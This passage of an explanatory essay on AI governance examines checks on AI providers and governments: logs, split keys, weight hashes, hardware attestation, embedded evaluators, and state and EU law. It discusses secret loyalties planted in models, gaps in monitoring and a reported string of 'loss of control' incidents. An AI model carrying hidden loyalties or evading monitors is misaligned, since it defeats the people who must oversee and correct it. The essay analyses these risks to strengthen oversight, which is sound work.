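Other signatories had more to gain. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that people need to run downloaded models, while Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power. Many of the smaller companies build products on models and would like to pay less for them.

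### Amodei's reply

Anthropic was the only leading American lab that did not sign. In a post Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei denied that the company had ever called for a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases".

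Amodei's main fear is also concentrated power, but in authoritarian states. He argues that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. This would be a clear example of exclusive access, and the danger would be the same whether or not anyone published the weights of other models. He does not consider in the post whether the leaders of an American company, or an elected government, could use a secret model in the same way.

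His second fear is misuse, which he writes may be a higher risk with open-weight models than with closed ones. He disputes the signatories' claim that wide access favours defenders. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He would rather test this than assume it, and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop large-scale distillation.

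Amodei answered the charge that Anthropic was protecting its business. He wrote that banning American companies from using open models would shield AI developers from competition, "but that has never been my goal". Anthropic does have a large business to protect. Axios reports that it reached a valuation of $965 billion in May and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The measures Amodei supports on chips and distillation would hold back some of its cheapest competitors. Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic too, though a large company can bear the cost more easily than a small one.

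The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible but says that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated actors. The investor David Sacks wrote that a regulator for AI would leave models waiting in long queues for approval. According to Fortune (2026), he accused Amodei of believing that frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute". That overstates Amodei's general position on open models, but it fairly describes how Anthropic first treated Mythos.

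Amodei and the signatories disagree less than it seems, because they mostly have different abilities in mind. Publishing the weights of a model that helps small businesses plan strategy or write software spreads economic power and adds little to the danger of a massacre. If the model can design a pandemic virus, publishing it gives the public very little protection against a tyrant and creates a great deal of new danger. But one general-purpose model may have both abilities, and its developer cannot publish one without the other.

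### Control by an elected government

Someone could accept all four premises and still think the power should be concentrated, provided an elected government holds it. This applies the Pentagon's argument from democratic authority to advanced AI as a whole. Forethought accepts that a single national project could reduce the race between companies, allow more spending on safety and make it harder for foreign spies to steal the weights.

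The main difficulty is that heads of state are among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. Davidson told Filan that mature democracies have resisted military coups well but look less secure against elected leaders who gradually remove the limits on their own power. His fullest example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Its leaders filled courts and the legislature with loyalists and changed laws, so for much of the transition they could claim to be acting legally.

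The argument for government control also relies partly on officials and soldiers being able to refuse to take part in abuse, but AI might replace them. Forethought warns that even without robot soldiers, cheap AI labour could let a government enforce laws selectively against political opponents.

Fear of a company-led coup could lead a government to put its allies in charge of the company, and those allies would then have the same exclusive access. Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court because it was an independent supplier, and there would be no such supplier if the government owned the only advanced AI project.

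## Checks that the provider cannot remove alone

A check on a provider is strongest when someone outside the company can keep it going. Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon had this protection, because neither side could dismiss the judges. A check that the provider's leaders can switch off by themselves is weaker, but it still has some value if other people would notice, because they might object, resign, sue or take their business elsewhere. For every proposal, it therefore matters who can disable it without another party's consent and whether anyone would notice.

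### Records and approvals inside the company

A company can start by recording every use of an unguarded model, including who used it, which version they ran and what they asked. It can also separate duties, so that one person requests access, another approves it and a third keeps the log. An engineer acting alone then could not give a chief executive an unlogged session.

Forethought recommends that this kind of security be "robust against senior executives". Written rules alone are unlikely to achieve that, since executives can change the rules and replace the people who apply them. For stronger protection, the company can encrypt the weights of its unguarded model and divide the key among several people, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. To require two people to unlock the weights, it picks a straight line on a graph and uses the height where the line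 crosses the vertical axis as the key. Each person gets a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the key, but a single point is useless because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. Real systems do this with very large whole numbers, and use curves when they require three or more people.

If all the key-holders are employees, the chief executive can replace them or order them to cooperate. If unlocking the weights requires a share of the key held by an outside body, the company cannot unlock that copy alone. But the company made the model, so it may have other copies. And once the key-holders have unlocked the weights, someone who controls the machine might be able to copy them.

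OpenAI's Control Room and Anthropic's planned logs have no such outside key-holder.

### What a hash of the weights shows

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The simplest version would add up the model's weights. If the weights are 3, 8 and 5, the total is 16, and changing the 8 to a 9 makes it 17. But changing the weights to 4, 7 and 5 still gives 16, so someone could easily alter the weights without changing the total.

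Cryptographic hash functions prevent this by scrambling the file's contents so thoroughly that changing one weight changes about half the bits in the result. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits for a file of any size, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, and finding one by guessing would take about 10^77 attempts. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights either, so a company can give the hash to an outsider without revealing its model.

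A hash can show that a model's weights changed after an audit, but not whether they were sound when audited. Suppose an auditor tests a model in March and records a hash of its weights. In June, the provider delivers what it says is the same model to an army, which calculates the hash again. If someone at the provider added a secret loyalty in April, the two hashes will differ. They will match if the loyalty was already there in February, and the auditor will have certified a corrupted model unless the March tests found it. A hash also cannot distinguish sabotage from a routine update, so the auditor has to examine the model again after every legitimate retraining.

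The edit that made Grok talk about "white genocide" would not have changed a hash of its weights, because it altered only the system prompt. A company would have to hash its prompts, classifiers and blocking thresholds as well.

If the company has the only copy of the original hash, its leaders can replace the model and the hash together. They cannot alter a copy that an outsider already holds. They could refuse to provide new copies, but the outsider would notice.

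### Logs and hardware that outsiders can check

Hashes can also protect a log. If each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, deleting entry 500 leaves entry 501 with a hash that no longer matches the entry before it. The company could hide the deletion by recalculating all the later hashes, but not if an outsider had already received one of them. Sending an outsider one hash every hour would make it very hard to rewrite old records secretly, and would reveal nothing about what anyone typed. Web browsers already rely on similar public logs to detect false security certificates for websites.

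Such a log can reveal that an entry was deleted, but not that a use of the model was never logged. An outsider could look for missing entries by comparing the log with the total computing the company used. Suppose the company runs a million AI processors around the clock, or 24 million processor-hours a day. Secretly retraining a model on 10,000 of them for a month would take 1% of that month's total, which is hard to hide. A two-hour conversation on eight processors takes 16 processor-hours, less than a millionth of one day's total. This comparison could therefore plausibly catch a leader who was retraining a model to be secretly loyal to them, but not one who was only asking a model for advice.

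Some processors can prove which software they are running, a feature called remote attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key inside the chip. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash with that key. An outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of software somebody has already inspected. The inspected software could include a logging program that sends every entry outside the company. If the provider removed that program, the hashes would no longer match.

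Apple has used this approach since 2024 on the servers that handle some AI requests from iPhones. A phone sends its request only to a server that proves it is running software Apple has listed in a public log. Apple's leaders therefore cannot secretly switch those servers to software that keeps customers' data without defeating the hardware's protections.

A provider's research computers would be harder to constrain. The proof covers only machines that outsiders know about, so a company could do secret work on others. The owner of a machine can also tamper with it. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to spy on a server's memory. They extracted secret keys from machines with Intel and AMD processors, in some cases the keys that sign these proofs. The attack requires physical access, which a provider with its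 own data centre has but few outside hackers do.

Hardware proof may be more useful for letting outsiders test a model. The developer doesn't want to share the weights, and the evaluator doesn't want to share the test questions, because the developer could then train the model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware methods that could keep both secret, and argues that current methods protect evaluators' privacy especially poorly. In the arrangements AI companies made with evaluators in 2026, the evaluators work on equipment the company supplies.

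### Evaluators who work inside the company

Outside testers have often received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such late tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every model used internally. A tester can't learn that by questioning a finished model, but an embedded evaluator could, with access comparable to an employee's.

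Dario Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 to bring such evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman soon made the same promise for OpenAI. On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

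Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture in December 2025, along with plans to train about 30,000 of the firm's staff on Claude. On the day of the September appointment, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on the independence of evaluators. They wrote that an evaluator should not belong to a leading AI company, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. The joint business group seems to break the second condition. A consultancy that earns money helping clients use Claude has a reason not to report that Claude is dangerous, even without pressure from Anthropic.

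Anthropic's other main evaluator, METR, is a nonprofit that measures the abilities and risks of AI models. It takes no payment from AI companies, although KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that they give it access to their models and let it use them for free. David Sacks and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

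The companies and the evaluators then argued about publication. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, cites two people who say Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. The terms that followed vary widely. Those in the table come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo's published statements.

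| Evaluator and company | Size or length | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | No figure | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
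| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview and can withhold some information | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, and OpenAI decides on requests for more | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

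OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These arrangements also include METR, which will study one large training run, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In the same report, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. It also says evaluators can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

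Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule matters especially for misconduct by executives. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that an executive ordered an unlogged session. Without a log, Apollo may have no other evidence, and OpenAI can decline to confirm the story. Apollo may then say publicly that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish the accusation.

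Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. They mostly examine whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI's tests would detect it. An evaluator looking for a model that works against OpenAI might not notice an executive using a model against the public. Anthropic, by contrast, wants evaluators to verify that it is keeping its commitments, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

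Employees can tell evaluators where to look, but they may be afraid to. OpenAI fired three employees in October, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to a CNBC article that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

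METR has already shown that an outsider with good access can contradict a company. It studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks, starting before the September promises. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

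Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify, but argued that the details could show other developers how to go faster. His reason is plausible, but Anthropic also benefits commercially from the secrecy, and it made the decision itself.

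Either company could end these arrangements, but the evaluators would know immediately. Transluce can also take its concerns directly to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted findings. This gives directors information that OpenAI's executives do not control, though only on the narrow subject Transluce is studying.

### What the law requires

A law is a check that a company cannot cancel on its own, unlike an evaluator's access. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also explain how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. A developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general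 can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

These rules partly solve the problem with Anthropic's pledge to pause. A company can still weaken its own plan, but it can't do so secretly, and the plan is enforceable until the company changes it. However, a fine of that size won't deter a company worth almost $2 trillion, and the plan itself may be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares 12 such documents against 65 criteria to determine what each one commits its company to do, because lawmakers increasingly rely on them. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. Its separate Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law, which OpenAI can presumably drop legally.

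SB 53 does not require an outside audit, but it protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. The company may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. The engineer who grants an executive's exception might not have such a job. Using a model to discredit a political opponent would also probably not count as a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, in one of several listed ways.

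New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. It does not require audits or add whistleblower protections beyond the state's general employment law. Illinois's SB 315 will require audits from 2028, but auditors will check only whether a company follows its own plan. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports a bill called the FRONTIER Act, under which outside experts would judge whether the plan keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds, which would matter most when a company follows a bad plan.

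The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their providers a year later. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, under which independent outside evaluators should assess the most capable models, with some exceptions. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the act. But the act's duties for model developers mainly concern models that a company puts on the European market, so a model used only internally may fall outside them.

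By contrast, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord's central promise as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge lets each company choose the evaluator and negotiate the access. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its November pilots. The pilots may well satisfy the accord, although they fall short of what Altman had promised. A company that stopped complying would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty.

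California sued OpenAI that same month. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The claims are unproven, but OpenAI could not stop the state from bringing them, and a court can order a company to produce internal records that it would not show an evaluator.

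### Several suppliers and shared access

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several companies and ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. If an army divides its systems equally among three suppliers, a secret loyalty in one supplier's models affects only a third of the systems. That supplier cannot undo the arrangement, because the government chooses its suppliers.

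Buying from several companies works as a check only if the suppliers are independent, since three products built on the same underlying model could all have the same secret loyalty. The other systems also have to resist a coup instead of staying out of it. This approach does not protect the public against the buyer, because having several suppliers makes each company's refusal matter less.

Forethought also wants AI companies to share their strongest abilities with several independent groups, and wants governments to build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. A legislature's staff could then use a model as capable as the president's to examine a proposed law or a military contract. Auditors could use one to search for secret loyalties too subtle for people to find. Transluce's access to at least one internal-only OpenAI model is a small step in this direction,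 but OpenAI decides which models Transluce sees. A provider could withdraw shared access at any time. The recipients would notice that immediately, but they would be much less likely to notice if the provider kept a better model for itself.

### Safeguards that leaders could remove

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of its recommended safeguards while seizing power. It still expects them to reduce the risk substantially, for three reasons. A leader cannot remove some safeguards alone, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service. Others become harder to remove if they impose little burden and people have accepted the reasons for them. And some leaders might consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, which safeguards could prevent from arising.

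The claim about technical enforcement is true only when the enforcer still controls the technology, and Anthropic does not control it on the Pentagon's systems. Government oversight binds a company's leaders but may not bind a head of state who appoints the overseers.

The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause is evidence against relying on companies to accept checks voluntarily. A log or a two-person rule is far less of a burden than halting research, so it may last longer. But OpenAI's unmonitored tests show that companies can neglect smaller safeguards too.

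The argument about opportunity is more convincing. A chief executive who has not decided to do anything wrong may never ask for an unlogged session if it means explaining the request to three people, one of them an outsider. A leader already determined to do wrong would have to remove the safeguards first, which would warn everyone who could see it. The warning is useful only if those people have the time and power to respond. Outsiders saw Anthropic drop its pledge and could only criticise. If a regulator could suspend a company's largest training runs when its logs stopped arriving, leaders would have much more to lose by switching off logging.

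Forethought adds that even powerful people have a reason to support these limits now, while none of them knows who will end up in control. That reason weakens as soon as one company or government believes it is clearly ahead, which is an argument for adopting the limits early.

| Check | Who can disable it without another party's consent? | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal logs, separated duties and approval by several employees | The company's leaders | The staff involved, but perhaps nobody outside |
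| Key shared with an outside body | Nobody, for that copy of the weights, but the company may use another copy | The outside body would not see the other copy |
| Hashes held outside | The company can stop supplying new ones but cannot alter old ones | Yes, when a hash fails to arrive or to match |
| Logs held outside | The company can stop sending entries or omit some | Yes for a gap or an altered entry, probably not for a short session nobody recorded |
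| Hardware proof | The company can use other machines or perhaps forge the proof | Only if the outsider knows about the machine and the forgery fails |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | Yes if it ends their access, but less surely if it hides something from them |
| White House accord | Any company that signed, for itself | Probably, if it has no evaluator to name |
| State and EU laws | Only lawmakers or courts, though a company can rewrite its own safety plan | In California, the company must publish significant changes within 30 days |
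| Whistleblower protection | Only lawmakers or courts | Only if an employee knows about the misuse and dares to report it |
| Buying from several providers | The buyer | The suppliers that lose the contracts, and any legislature that reviews them |
| Sharing restricted abilities | The provider | Yes if it ends access, probably not if it keeps a better model secret |
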